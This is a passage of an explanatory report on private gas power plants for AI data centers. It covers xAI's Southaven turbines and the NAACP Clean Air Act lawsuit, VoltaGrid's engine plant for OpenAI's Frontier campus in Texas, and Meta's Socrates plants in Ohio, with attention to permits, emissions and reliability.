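The Colossus 2 data center is also in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech acquired the land in July 2025. On July 25 an xAI vice president told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to install gas turbines there. Four days later the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt from permits. It considered them "mobile" because each would stay on a portable unit such as a flatbed trailer, and "temporary" because each would be on the site for less than twelve months. The letter is an exhibit to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

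The first three turbines arrived on August 1. Aerial photographs showed 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which puts their combined capacity at 495 MW or more. Some of the turbines are called mobile but weigh more than 200,000 pounds each and are about as long as two semi-trailers end to end, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The NAACP also says that xAI laid concrete pads under the turbines, built exhaust stacks three stories high and installed at least ten transformers.

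xAI kept adding turbines after the NAACP threatened to sue. It had 33 by mid-April 2026 and 46 by early May, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines So It Naturally Added More*. Court filings put the number at 57 in June, and by the end of July it was 69.

Meanwhile, MZX Tech had applied in August 2025 for a permit for a permanent plant on the same site, with different machines, and it revised the application in January. Residents could comment on the draft at a public hearing in Southaven in February. State officials approved the final permit on an election day in March, at a meeting in Jackson, nearly three hours away, as Floodlight reported in *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. One resident, a physician's assistant, told Floodlight that she and her husband were reconsidering whether to raise a family in the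 town.

The permit covers 41 turbines totaling about 1,200 MW. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit, appealed the permit on behalf of the NAACP and two local groups (*Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi*, 2026). The center also represents the NAACP in its separate lawsuit, which concerns only the turbines that xAI ran without a permit.

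The permanent turbines are late. In July, xAI agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines, according to Nguyen (2026) in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. Campbell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines* that the removal would finish in about a year. By the end of August, the company had shut down 11 of them, as Bennett (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*.

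The state also let xAI run some of the temporary turbines for five months beyond the original twelve because the permanent ones were delayed. Lin (2026) reports in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* that the department still considers them in compliance with state rules. But in its 2025 letter, the department called the turbines temporary because they would be gone within a year, and those that stay for seventeen months do not meet that description.

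xAI's need for power in Southaven is still growing. Musk announced two more data centers there in the fall, nicknamed Gun Range and Spam, and expected them to start operating in November and December, according to Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*.

### When a turbine on a trailer is stationary

Under US law, the owner of a new stationary source of air pollution, such as a factory or a power plant, generally needs a permit before starting construction, and the permit limits the source's emissions. Cars, trains, construction equipment and other mobile sources need no such permit, but their manufacturers have to meet federal emission standards.

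Federal regulations treat a portable engine, such as a diesel generator that a contractor brings to a job on a trailer, as a nonroad engine. Nonroad engines count as mobile sources, even if they stand still while they work. An engine loses nonroad status if it stays in one place for more than twelve months or if it is subject to the emission standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets for new stationary sources.

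EPA has such standards for gas turbines. They apply to any stationary turbine that can burn at least 10 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 1 MW. The smallest turbine at Southaven generates 13 MW. A turbine counts as stationary if it is neither self-propelled nor "intended to be propelled while performing its function", even if it is mounted on a vehicle "for portability". xAI's turbines are stationary under this definition because none of them travel while generating power.

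In its turbine rule of January 15, 2026, EPA rejected the theory that large gas turbines are exempt from permits as nonroad engines. This closed off a circular argument that a turbine on a trailer is a nonroad engine because the standards for stationary turbines do not apply to it, and that those standards do not apply because it is a nonroad engine. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP alongside the Southern Environmental Law Center, reads the rule as requiring a permit before such a turbine runs. Its *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* presents thermal drone footage of the Southaven turbines operating nearly two weeks after the rule came out.

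Mississippi based the exemption on its own rules. Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting federal air quality standards, and federal courts can enforce the plan once EPA approves it. Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit for every new stationary source outside fifteen exempt categories, one of which is mobile sources. The NAACP argues that no category exempts equipment just because it is temporary. If that is right, the twelve-month limit in the state's letter is irrelevant, and the exemption depends entirely on whether the turbines are mobile.

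Southaven's county officially meets federal air standards. In such areas, a plant that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides (NOx) needs the most demanding kind of construction permit. The owner must then install the best available pollution controls and use modeling to show that the plant will not cause the area to exceed those standards.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

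Private citizens and organizations can sue companies that violate the Clean Air Act. For most claims, they must first give 60 days' notice so that the government can take over the case. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026. Neither EPA nor Mississippi acted against xAI, and the NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in Mississippi on April 14, 60 days later.

It asked the court to declare the plant illegal, shut down the turbines until they have permits, require pollution controls and impose penalties. The maximum penalty is $124,426 per day of violation, or about $45 million a year. That is small compared with the billions that a large off-grid plant costs, or that a company loses when a finished data center has no power, so an order to stop the turbines is a much greater threat to xAI than the fines.

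On May 6 the NAACP asked for such an order before trial, in the form of a preliminary injunction. To get one, it has to persuade the judge that it will probably win, that its members will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, that this harm outweighs the harm to xAI, and that an injunction serves the public interest. The NAACP argued that the six turbines xAI had added to the original 27 by mid-April would be enough by themselves to require an air permit, as Bloomberg Law reported in *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

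The injunction brief includes statements from NAACP members who live near the plant. A nurse who rents a home less than a mile away says in the complaint that she wears earplugs at night against the noise and worries about her lungs. A couple five and a half miles away use their garden less and have discussed moving. The main legal purpose of these accounts is to show that particular members have something at stake, which an organization must do to sue on their behalf. The accounts cannot establish that the turbines have made anyone ill, and the NAACP does not need them to.

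### The defenses of xAI, Mississippi and the federal government

xAI asked the court in June to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines are mobile and therefore exempt, and that it had relied on the state regulator's letter. It also argued that the NAACP cannot sue for its members, that the Clean Air Act gives states the main responsibility for air quality, and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional because enforcing federal law is the president's job.

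The reliance argument has some merit for the first turbines, since most people would consider it reasonable for a company to ask the regulator whether it needs a permit and rely on a written answer that it doesn't. The argument is much weaker for the 42 of 69 temporary turbines that xAI installed after EPA had rejected the nonroad theory and the NAACP had told the company in writing why it thought the plant was illegal.

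Mississippi sided with xAI. Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines* that state lawyers called the lawsuit a threat to the state's ability to regulate its own environment.

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and to have it dismissed for good. It argued that the executive branch decides when to enforce federal law and may therefore end a private lawsuit it opposes. The federal government had never joined a citizen suit against a private company to seek the suit's dismissal, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. The argument did not depend on xAI's reading of the permit rules, which would have been awkward to defend after EPA's decision in January.

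The Justice Department also invoked national security. In a supporting declaration, a Pentagon official wrote that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, gives the military "critical support" and had played a part in recent attacks on Iran. The official argued that the military's ability to do its job would suffer if xAI could not keep improving Grok (Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026). In October, xAI told a federal appeals court that the military relied on Grok for "targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict" (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026).

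The government's claims, even if true, do not show that Colossus 2 needs turbines without permits, since xAI has already agreed to remove them. They show only that the military needs Grok, and perhaps that Grok needs Colossus 2. The government's better argument is that xAI could lose much of the data center's power for months if the court stopped the temporary turbines before the permanent ones were ready. A judge can weigh that risk when deciding whether to grant an injunction, without dismissing the whole lawsuit.

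### Judge Brown's rulings

For three months, Judge Debra Brown did not rule on the government's motion. On September 18, the Justice Department treated the delay as a denial and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case.

Brown issued her first ruling on October 19. She allowed the government to join the lawsuit but held that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to end a suit over the plaintiffs' objection. In her view, Congress meant to let citizens sue even when federal and state authorities choose not to enforce the law. According to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), she also found the September appeal premature and gave the government until October 23 to file a formal claim if it wanted to take part.

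The government filed a claim against the NAACP by the deadline. It asked Brown to declare that its right to join a citizen suit includes a right to dismiss the suit, and that the case cannot continue if the government objects (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). She had refused a similar request four days earlier.

On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP may sue under the Clean Air Act and that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. She also held that citizen suits are constitutional, because people who bring them sue in their own name over harm to themselves and so "are not exercising the federal government's executive power" (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

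Brown accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view that the turbines were exempt, but held that this view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The regulator's letter may still help xAI, because courts consider a company's good faith when they set penalties.

Neither ruling decides whether xAI violated the Clean Air Act, what it would owe, or whether the turbines must stop. But the second rejects xAI's main justification for having no permit, which will make the case hard for the company to win. A district judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, so another court could disagree, but companies that run turbines on trailers elsewhere still have good reason to worry.

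As of early December, there was no sign of a decision on the injunction or of a new appeal against either ruling. The delay favors xAI, which plans to remove the last temporary turbines by the middle of 2027, after almost two years of use. If it does, an injunction may come too late to matter, and the NAACP would be left mainly with its claim for penalties.

### What the turbines could emit

The emission figures in the lawsuit are estimates of the plant's potential to emit, meaning the tonnage it could release in a year at full operation. The estimates have risen as the number of turbines has grown. The table compares them with the figures for the plant that Mississippi approved in March.

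| Turbines at Southaven | NOx, tons a year | Fine particles, tons a year | Carbon monoxide, tons a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary, December 2025 | 1,733 | 182 | 588 | NAACP |
| 33 temporary, April 2026 | 2,508 | 236 | 837 | NAACP |
| Later temporary fleet, fall 2026 | over 5,000 | – | – | Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* |
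| 41 permanent, under the March 2026 permit | almost 425 | nearly 20 | – | NAACP; Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) |

The six turbines that xAI added in March and April raised the NOx estimate by 775 tons, or about 129 tons each, twice the average of the first 27. They emit more because all six were larger models, whose only pollution control was water injection, which cools the flame so that less NOx forms. xAI fitted its 14 smallest turbines with selective catalytic reduction, which passes the exhaust over a catalyst that turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water.

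Per megawatt, the first 27 turbines could emit about ten times as much NOx as the permanent plant. This difference is the best evidence of how much the permit requirement can reduce emissions in practice. Once MZX Tech's engineers had to satisfy a regulator, they could design a plant with more than twice the capacity and a quarter of the NOx, although the cleaner machines took longer to arrive.

Formaldehyde, which causes cancer, is a smaller part of the total but has a much lower legal threshold. A plant that could emit 10 tons of it a year is a major source under federal rules. The NAACP estimated 19 tons for the first 27 turbines, and the later estimate is 47 tons.

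The turbines' actual emissions are probably lower than all these figures, since few plants run every machine at full power all year. When a photographer flew over the site with a thermal camera in October 2025, at least nine of the 18 turbines were running. The NAACP's claim that the plant is by far the largest industrial source of NOx in the Memphis area also relies on potential emissions, which it compares with the 743 tons that the next largest source actually emitted in 2020. Even so, the first 27 turbines would have emitted more than that source at less than half of their potential.

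xAI's environmental consultants gave the state a more favorable account of the controls. They wrote in November 2025 that all the smaller turbines were running with catalysts and all the TM2500s, the main larger model, with water injection. In December they added that nine new turbines would not start until workers had fitted their controls. According to the NAACP, the catalysts on the new small turbines were still incomplete on January 8. That does not contradict the consultants unless those turbines were already running.

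### Air quality and health near the sites

The plant is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school. Most of the evidence about its effect on the neighbors comes from computer models, and the most detailed study covers the permanent plant, not the temporary turbines.

The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned that study from EmPower Analytics Group, a consultancy that the environmental health scientist Michael Cork helped found. Cork's team modeled how pollution from the 41 permitted turbines would spread. They estimated that fine-particle levels would rise by up to 0.5 micrograms per cubic meter, with the largest increases in Whitehaven and Westwood in Tennessee and in Southaven and Horn Lake in Mississippi. The added risk of death there would be similar to an average American's yearly risk of dying in a drunk-driving crash. The team estimated the total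 health damage at $30 million to $44 million a year, from early deaths, asthma, heart attacks, hospital visits and missed school days.

The lawyers who paid for the study are suing xAI, which is a reason to check the study's assumptions. The Southern Environmental Law Center puts the permanent plant's direct fine-particle emissions at nearly 20 tons a year, while the NAACP's expert put those of the first 27 turbines, with less than half the capacity, at 182 tons. Better controls are unlikely to explain the ninefold difference, because catalysts that remove NOx do little about particles. Either one figure is wrong or the two rest on very different assumptions. If the permit's figure of nearly 20 tons is too low, the study probably understates the damage. However, the error in the total would be smaller than the error in direct emissions, because particles also form downwind from NOx.

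Damage estimates of this kind are also hard to compare between sites. Vantage's plant in Virginia has about a ninth of the capacity but a higher estimate, which also counted diesel generators.

In its modeling for the permit, MZX Tech found that the permanent plant's pollution would exceed "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers from the stacks, according to the NAACP. These levels are screening thresholds well below the air quality standards, and a plant that exceeds one needs closer study but may still be lawful. The NAACP argues from this result that the temporary turbines, which could emit more than four times as much NOx, must affect at least as wide an area. That is plausible for NOx, but the two sets of turbines have different stacks, and stack height affects where pollution comes down.

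Chunrong Jia, an environmental health professor at the University of Memphis, found that the turbines at Colossus 1 did not threaten local air quality if xAI's claims were accurate, the Daily Memphian reported in *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are true*. He modeled the turbines at the request of the Memphis mayor's administration, without pay from the city, using information from xAI's permit application. The application covered 15 turbines, but the site had 35 at its peak. His result supports the case for the permit, but it cannot show that the air was safe while all 35 were running.

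Measurements from the area's air monitors do not show how much the turbines affect air quality either. Ozone, which forms when NOx reacts with other pollutants in sunlight, has exceeded the federal standard for several years in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven. The number of high-ozone days in DeSoto County has been rising since 2019, five years before xAI brought its first turbine to Memphis. The turbines cannot have caused the problem, but they add to it. Measuring how much would require monitors close to the plant and readings from before August 2025 for comparison.

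## OpenAI in Shackelford County: running without the grid

Vantage Data Centers is building a campus called Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas, near OpenAI's first large site at Abilene. Its ten buildings will hold 1.4 GW of computers for OpenAI, and more than 500 piston engines will supply all the electricity. Unlike Abilene, which has a grid connection as well as its own turbines, Frontier has no grid connection, and Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists no public plan for one. VoltaGrid, which will run the engines, therefore has to make a single plant as reliable as a public grid with thousands of generators.

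### Who owns, runs and pays for what

Vantage, which also runs the off-grid plant in Sterling, Virginia, is developing the buildings and plans to invest more than $25 billion, according to Bisnow's *Vantage Plans $25B, 10-Building Data Center Campus In Central Texas*. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) puts the capital cost of the finished site at $53 billion. VoltaGrid will build and operate the power plant, which will use Jenbacher engines from INNIO and run on gas from the pipeline company Energy Transfer.

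Oracle will pay VoltaGrid more than $1 billion a year to supply electricity to one OpenAI site in Texas, according to Lim, Ford and Gould's *VoltaGrid Weighing Public Listing or Sale, Riding the AI Wave* (2026). They did not name the site, but it is almost certainly Frontier, the only campus for which Oracle (2025) lists VoltaGrid as a partner. If the computers ran at full power all year, $1 billion would come to about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour they used. The gas may cost extra, because Energy Transfer has agreed to supply Oracle with about 900 million cubic feet a day for three data centers, according to Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025). At full output, Frontier's engines would burn roughly half of that.

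### Not yet running

Oracle scheduled the first building to be ready in the second half of 2026, and in September Holbrook and colleagues expected operations to begin "imminently". By early December there was no public report that operations had begun.

On November 19, Texas gave VoltaGrid a permit for 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW, replacing one for 210 engines totaling 709 MW. Thomas (2026) reported the change the next day in Cleanview's newsletter and described construction as well underway. The smaller permit probably did not delay the first buildings, since 709 MW of engines could support about 400 MW of computers, enough for roughly three of the ten buildings.

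Forecasts for the opening differ by most of a year. Cleanview compared the site with Abilene and expected first power between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. Epoch AI estimates August 2027 for Building 1, which adds six months for installing and testing equipment to the February 2027 completion date in a state filing. It expects the tenth building in November 2028. Work on Building 7 was not due to start until mid-November 2026, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026).

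These dates conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI estimates when a whole building will be working, while a developer can switch on part of it earlier. Still, satellite images from April showed no generators at the site, so a September start was ambitious.

### VoltaGrid and electricity as a service

VoltaGrid, founded in Houston in 2020, began by supplying power to oilfields and mines. A VoltaGrid plant in Midland, Texas, supplies 70 MW to oil well pumps and a fracking site, according to Power Magazine's *Oracle Taps VoltaGrid for 2.3-GW Modular Gas Fleet*. Its chief executive, Nathan Ough, had earlier co-founded a company that supplies mobile storage units for natural gas. That experience is useful because suppliers like VoltaGrid can truck compressed gas to a site whose pipeline is not ready.

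VoltaGrid chooses, buys and repairs the engines, and the customer buys the electricity. According to Pandey and colleagues, such a contract typically covers the amount of power and energy, the permitted variation in voltage and frequency, the share of the time that power must be available, and the months from signing to first operation. A utility offers much the same service, but its agreements with large customers usually carry weaker penalties for late delivery or outages. The private supplier takes on more of that risk and charges for it.

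To pay for its plants up front, VoltaGrid arranged $5 billion of debt in late 2025, with $2 billion in notes due in 2030 and a $3 billion credit line secured on its assets. Sidley (2025), the law firm that represented VoltaGrid, put the company's contracts at more than 4.3 GW. In May 2026, the oilfield services company Halliburton and funds managed by Blackstone led a $1 billion equity investment in VoltaGrid. Of this, $775 million was new capital and the rest went to existing shareholders (w.media's *VoltaGrid secures US$1 billion investment to augment power infrastructure for data centers* (2026)).

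At the usual $5 billion or so per gigawatt of IT capacity, Frontier's plant would cost around $7 billion. Payments of $1 billion a year would take seven years to cover that, even if VoltaGrid had no operating expenses. The notes fall due about two years after the last building is likely to open, so VoltaGrid will probably have to refinance them. Lenders will then want to know whether Oracle can keep paying.

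### Why 1.4 GW of computers needs 2.3 GW of engines

VoltaGrid ordered 92 power packs of about 25 MW each from INNIO. Together they supply 2.3 GW, 64% more than the computers need. Pandey and colleagues attribute most of the difference to cooling. On the hottest days, a Texas data center can need 1.4 to 1.5 times the power its computers use, which at Frontier means 2.0 to 2.1 GW. Spare engines add 10 to 17%.

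The November permit allows more than this, up to 250 engines of 3.22 MW and up to 370 of 4.80 MW. VoltaGrid may install fewer engines than the permit allows. Different power ratings may also explain part of the gap, since Holbrook and colleagues list the larger model at 4.25 MW.

Gas turbines produce less power in hot weather, just as cooling demand peaks, because hot air is thinner and they take in less of it. INNIO says its engines keep their full output up to 50 °C (122 °F), according to Data Center Frontier's *INNIO and VoltaGrid*. If so, VoltaGrid needs fewer spare generators for a Texas summer than it would with turbines.

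Engineers use N for the number of machines needed to carry the load. An N+1 plant has one spare, so it can lose a machine and still carry the full load. An N+1+1 plant has a second spare, so it can lose a machine while another is out for maintenance. On a large site, the "1" may stand for a group of machines.

Most data centers keep separate diesel generators for emergencies, but INNIO describes the VoltaGrid system as providing everyday, backup and peak power from the same engines. Frontier will instead have 20 diesel engines for black starts, which means restarting the plant without grid power after it stops completely. A gas engine needs electricity for its controls and pumps before it can start, so the diesels have to supply it to the first gas engines.

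### The odds of a shortfall

Pandey and colleagues describe two fleets for a data center that needs 200 MW, one with nine 30 MW turbines and one with twenty-six 11 MW engines. Suppose that each machine is available 95% of the time and that failures are independent, so a breakdown in one machine does not make a breakdown in another more likely. The probability that at least m of n machines are available is then

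P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n,

where p is 0.95 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k machines out of n. Seven turbines or nineteen engines are enough to carry 200 MW.

For the turbines, the chance is 63.0% that all nine are available, 29.9% that exactly eight are and 6.3% that exactly seven are, for a total of 99.2%. The table shows this result, the one for the engines, and those for two other fleets that help explain the difference.

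| Fleet | Machines needed | Total capacity | Full load available | Expected shortfall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 turbines of 30 MW | 7 | 270 MW | 99.2% | 73 hours |
| 11 turbines of 30 MW | 7 | 330 MW | 99.99% | 1 hour |
| 25 engines of 11 MW | 19 | 275 MW | 99.98% | 1.5 hours |
| 26 engines of 11 MW | 19 | 286 MW | 99.997% | 14 minutes |

The 26 engines have slightly more total capacity than the nine turbines, but they fall short less often mainly because their capacity is split among more units. With 25 engines, the two fleets are almost the same size, and the turbines still fall short about fifty times as often, because three of the nine turbines will be unavailable at the same time fairly often, while seven of the 25 engines almost never will. To do as well as the 25 engines, the turbine plant needs two more turbines and 60 MW more capacity.

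A shortfall in this calculation rarely means a blackout. With six of nine turbines running, the plant still makes 180 MW, and the operator can switch off a tenth of the load. The calculation also treats all downtime as random, which somewhat understates the reliability of both fleets, because operators can schedule maintenance for cool days, when the data center needs less power.

In another respect, the formula is too favorable, especially to the turbines, because it counts every machine that could run, including idle ones. In the example, seven turbines run at about 95% of their capacity. If one trips, the plant immediately loses a seventh of its power, and the eighth turbine needs five to ten minutes to start. Until then, something else has to cover the gap, or computers have to shut down. The engine plant runs 23 engines at about 80%, so if one stops, the other 22 can make up the difference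 by raising their output slightly.

### When the gas stops

The assumption that engines fail independently does not hold if the gas supply is interrupted, because every engine at Frontier needs gas and the spares would stop along with the rest. If the gas failed for one day a year, no fleet, however large, could be available more than 99.73% of the time. The expected shortfall with 26 engines would rise from 14 minutes a year to just over 24 hours.

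In the winter freeze of 2021, extreme cold knocked several large gas plants in Texas offline while demand for heating soared, according to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025). The grid operator had to cut power to homes and businesses to prevent a collapse. A grid connection at Frontier would help with many kinds of failure, but it might be of little use in a similar freeze, when the grid would also be short of power.

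VoltaGrid has a firm supply from Energy Transfer's pipelines and storage, which should protect it from the cuts that customers with interruptible contracts face when a pipeline is full. But it could still lose gas if a pipeline broke. Holbrook and colleagues list safeguards that a site may need, including separate pipeline feeds, liquefied gas stored on-site, engines that can burn a second fuel, and spare compressors. They also note that a change in the gas's composition can force engines to reduce their output, and would affect all of them at once.

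### What the grid normally supplies

Current on the US grid alternates at 60 cycles a second, and generators and motors are built for that frequency. When a data center suddenly draws more power, the extra energy at first comes from the generators' heavy rotors, which slow down slightly. The frequency falls with them until the engines burn more fuel. The rotors' resistance to changes in speed is called inertia.

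When load jumps, the frequency initially falls at a rate of f × ΔP / (2E), where f is the frequency, ΔP is the jump in load and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. In a 200 MW island whose machines store 200 megajoules, or one second of its full output, a 20 MW jump would start the frequency falling at 3 hertz a second. On a grid with a thousand times as much stored energy, the same jump would start it falling at only 0.003 hertz a second. Ontiveros and colleagues explain that nine minutes below 59.4 hertz is enough to trigger protective breakers on the Texas grid. The island would fall from 60 hertz to that level in a fifth of a second if nothing responded.

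A circuit breaker also needs a surge of current to detect and disconnect a short circuit. Engines and turbines can deliver five to ten times their rated current into a fault. Holbrook and colleagues report that batteries, solar panels and fuel cells connect through electronics that limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times their rated current, which may be too little for ordinary breakers to work reliably. Frontier's engines should produce plenty of fault current when most of them are running, but less when few are.

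### Why AI load swings

In an ordinary cloud data center, thousands of customers run unrelated tasks, so their power demand averages out. When a company trains an AI model, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips work in step. They draw full power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results or save the model's state. At the end of a run, the load can collapse altogether.

Meta had this problem while training its Llama 3 model on 24,000 chips, which drew about 30 MW. It reported power swings of tens of megawatts, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. In response, engineers used a software setting that makes idle chips run meaningless calculations so that they keep drawing power. At gigawatt scale, the wasted electricity would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

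At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such oscillations can match the natural frequency at which a turbine's shaft twists and wear the shaft out early. Holbrook and colleagues report that xAI responded by installing a first phase of 150 MW of Tesla Megapack batteries, which absorb power when the load dips and return it when the load rises. Their capacity is more than seven times the largest of these swings, possibly because xAI also uses them as backup.

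### Batteries, flywheels and condensers

Off-grid plants use three main devices to steady their power. One is the synchronous condenser, essentially a generator with no engine attached. It spins in step with the plant's generators and steadies the voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no useful work but keeps the voltage up.

| Device | Main use | How long it can help | Fault current | Sources |
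|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | follows fast load swings; backup power | typically 2–4 hours | low | Pandey and colleagues; Holbrook and colleagues |
| Flywheel | supplies or absorbs power during sudden changes | 5–30 seconds | depends on how it connects | Pandey and colleagues |
| Synchronous condenser | steadies voltage; adds inertia | seconds | high | Pandey and colleagues; ABB |

Of the three, only a battery can carry the load while a spare turbine starts. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that condensers for a 1 GW data center would cost $10 million to $20 million, less than half a percent of the cost of its power plant.

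VoltaGrid chose condensers with flywheels attached. ABB, a Swiss engineering company, took orders for 27 of them, with the first due to operate by April 2026 (ABB 2025), and later announced another 35 (ABB 2026). ABB does not name the sites, but it is a partner at Frontier, so some of the units are probably going there. VoltaGrid promises "zero reliance on battery storage" in its work for Oracle, which is unusual. At Liberty Energy, another supplier, battery capacity averages half of gas capacity across data center customers.

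The design could plausibly handle load swings that last a few seconds. If the load drops by hundreds of megawatts for several minutes, as it might at the end of a training run, the flywheels will not be enough and the engines will have to reduce their output. A large fleet of small engines is well suited to this because the operator can shut some down and keep the others running efficiently. But VoltaGrid has yet to show that this works with more than 500 engines and 1.4 GW of AI chips.

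### Keeping 500 engines running

Pandey and colleagues calculate that if each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, a fleet of 500 needs more than 2,000 services a year, or about 40 a week. The work is fairly predictable, and taking one engine out of service reduces Frontier's capacity by only about 0.2%. A turbine overhaul is more disruptive. Some vendors replace the turbine's whole core and take the old core away for repair.

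Jenbacher engines can also need major work after 60,000 or 80,000 hours, which is every seven and a half to ten years at 8,000 hours a year. Making 2.3 GW takes about 540 engines of 4.25 MW each, so VoltaGrid should expect an average of 54 to 72 major overhauls a year. If all the engines start within about two years of one another and run for similar hours, most will need the work at around the same time, in the mid-to-late 2030s. VoltaGrid could spread the overhauls out by running some engines for more hours than others from the beginning.

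Oracle expects the whole campus to provide more than 1,600 permanent jobs but gives no separate figure for the power plant. Building an engine plant requires electricians, as well as millwrights to install and align heavy machinery. It doesn't require boilermakers, who are essential for a combined-cycle plant and number only about 10,200 in the United States. Much of Frontier's plant will come as ready-made packs, and factory assembly eases the shortage of electricians. According to Holbrook and colleagues, moving a project's electrical and mechanical work into a factory cuts licensed electricians' on-site hours by about 85%.

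### How reliable private plants have been

Skeptics doubt that a company can match the grid's reliability with one plant. Holbrook and colleagues quote critics who call such plants "science experiments", and respond that on-site plants already power about 3 GW of computers. That figure shows that the plants can run, but it doesn't measure how often they stop. In the same article, they mention that people in the industry are talking more often about reliability problems.

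The 3 GW is also weaker evidence for Frontier than it looks, because some of the largest sites in operation, including Colossus 1 and Abilene, now have grid connections. Vantage's plant in Virginia is a closer match, but it has only eight turbines and has run for only about a year. VoltaGrid's own 70 MW plant at Midland is about a thirtieth the size of Frontier's.

Very little operating data is public. The clearest figure comes from a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, where Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, or about 41 hours of downtime. The US grid averages 99.93%, or about six hours of downtime a year. The Sparks site runs on solar panels and used car batteries with the grid as backup, so its record is poor evidence of how reliable gas engines are.

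Some buyers will accept less than that. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that plan for 99% or 99.9% while they run without the grid and expect to do better once they connect. At 99%, a data center would be without full power for 88 hours a year. A company might tolerate that for training models, but probably not for serving millions of users. VoltaGrid and Oracle have not published the target in their contract. Utilities report their outages to the federal government every year, but a private plant with one customer generally doesn't have to. Even after Frontier opens, outsiders may not learn how often its power fails.

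## Meta in New Albany: the cost of private power

Two private gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, supply 400 MW to Meta's data centers in New Albany, near Columbus, Ohio. The pipeline company Williams built them and sells Meta the electricity for an estimated $140 to $160 per megawatt-hour. That is probably far more than grid power would cost. It may still be a good purchase, depending on how long Meta would have waited for the grid and how much a data center earns once it opens.

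### Why Ohio came early

AEP Ohio, the main utility in the Columbus area, stopped accepting applications for new data center connections in March 2023. The freeze lasted until 2025, and Meta told Elliott and Stevens that it influenced the decision to go off-grid. The lines were no less crowded when the freeze ended, and by the end of that year AEP was warning of waits until late 2031.

Gas was easier to get. New Albany is near the western edge of a large gas deposit, and Williams needed only about 20 miles of new pipe to reach two interstate pipelines, according to S&P Global. The town had no gas-fired power plant when its mayor, Sloan Spalding, learned around the start of 2025 that a data center developer wanted to build one. By March 2026 three were under construction, two of them for Meta. In June the state approved a fifth, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves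 fifth natural gas power plant* (2026).

Ohio also approved the plants quickly. Williams made its first filings with the Ohio Power Siting Board, which reviews large energy projects, in March 2025, and Socrates South was running 17 months later. Fisher and Abi-Nader count about three months of permitting and 14 months of construction from the board's records in *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity* (2026). In Virginia, Vantage waited 16 months for its air permit alone.

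Fisher and Abi-Nader, who campaign for state laws that make off-grid plants easier to build, compare those three months with a typical 7.4 years for gas projects in PJM's territory. The longer figure presumably includes the wait for a grid connection, which an off-grid plant skips. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of the time Williams saved, but not of how efficient Ohio's regulators are.

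### The Socrates plants

Socrates South has 15 turbines of three different models: three of 23 MW, nine of 16.5 MW and three of 14.3 MW. It also has 15 Caterpillar piston engines of 3.1 MW each. The total capacity is about 306 MW, and the plant has to deliver 200 MW. The turbines supply steady power, and the engines start quickly when a turbine trips. Together, the engines produce just over 46 MW, enough to replace the two largest turbines.

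Pandey and colleagues call the design a patchwork and conclude that Williams prioritized speed over easy maintenance. Williams's mechanics need parts and training for four kinds of machine, while a developer that could wait would have ordered only one or two kinds.

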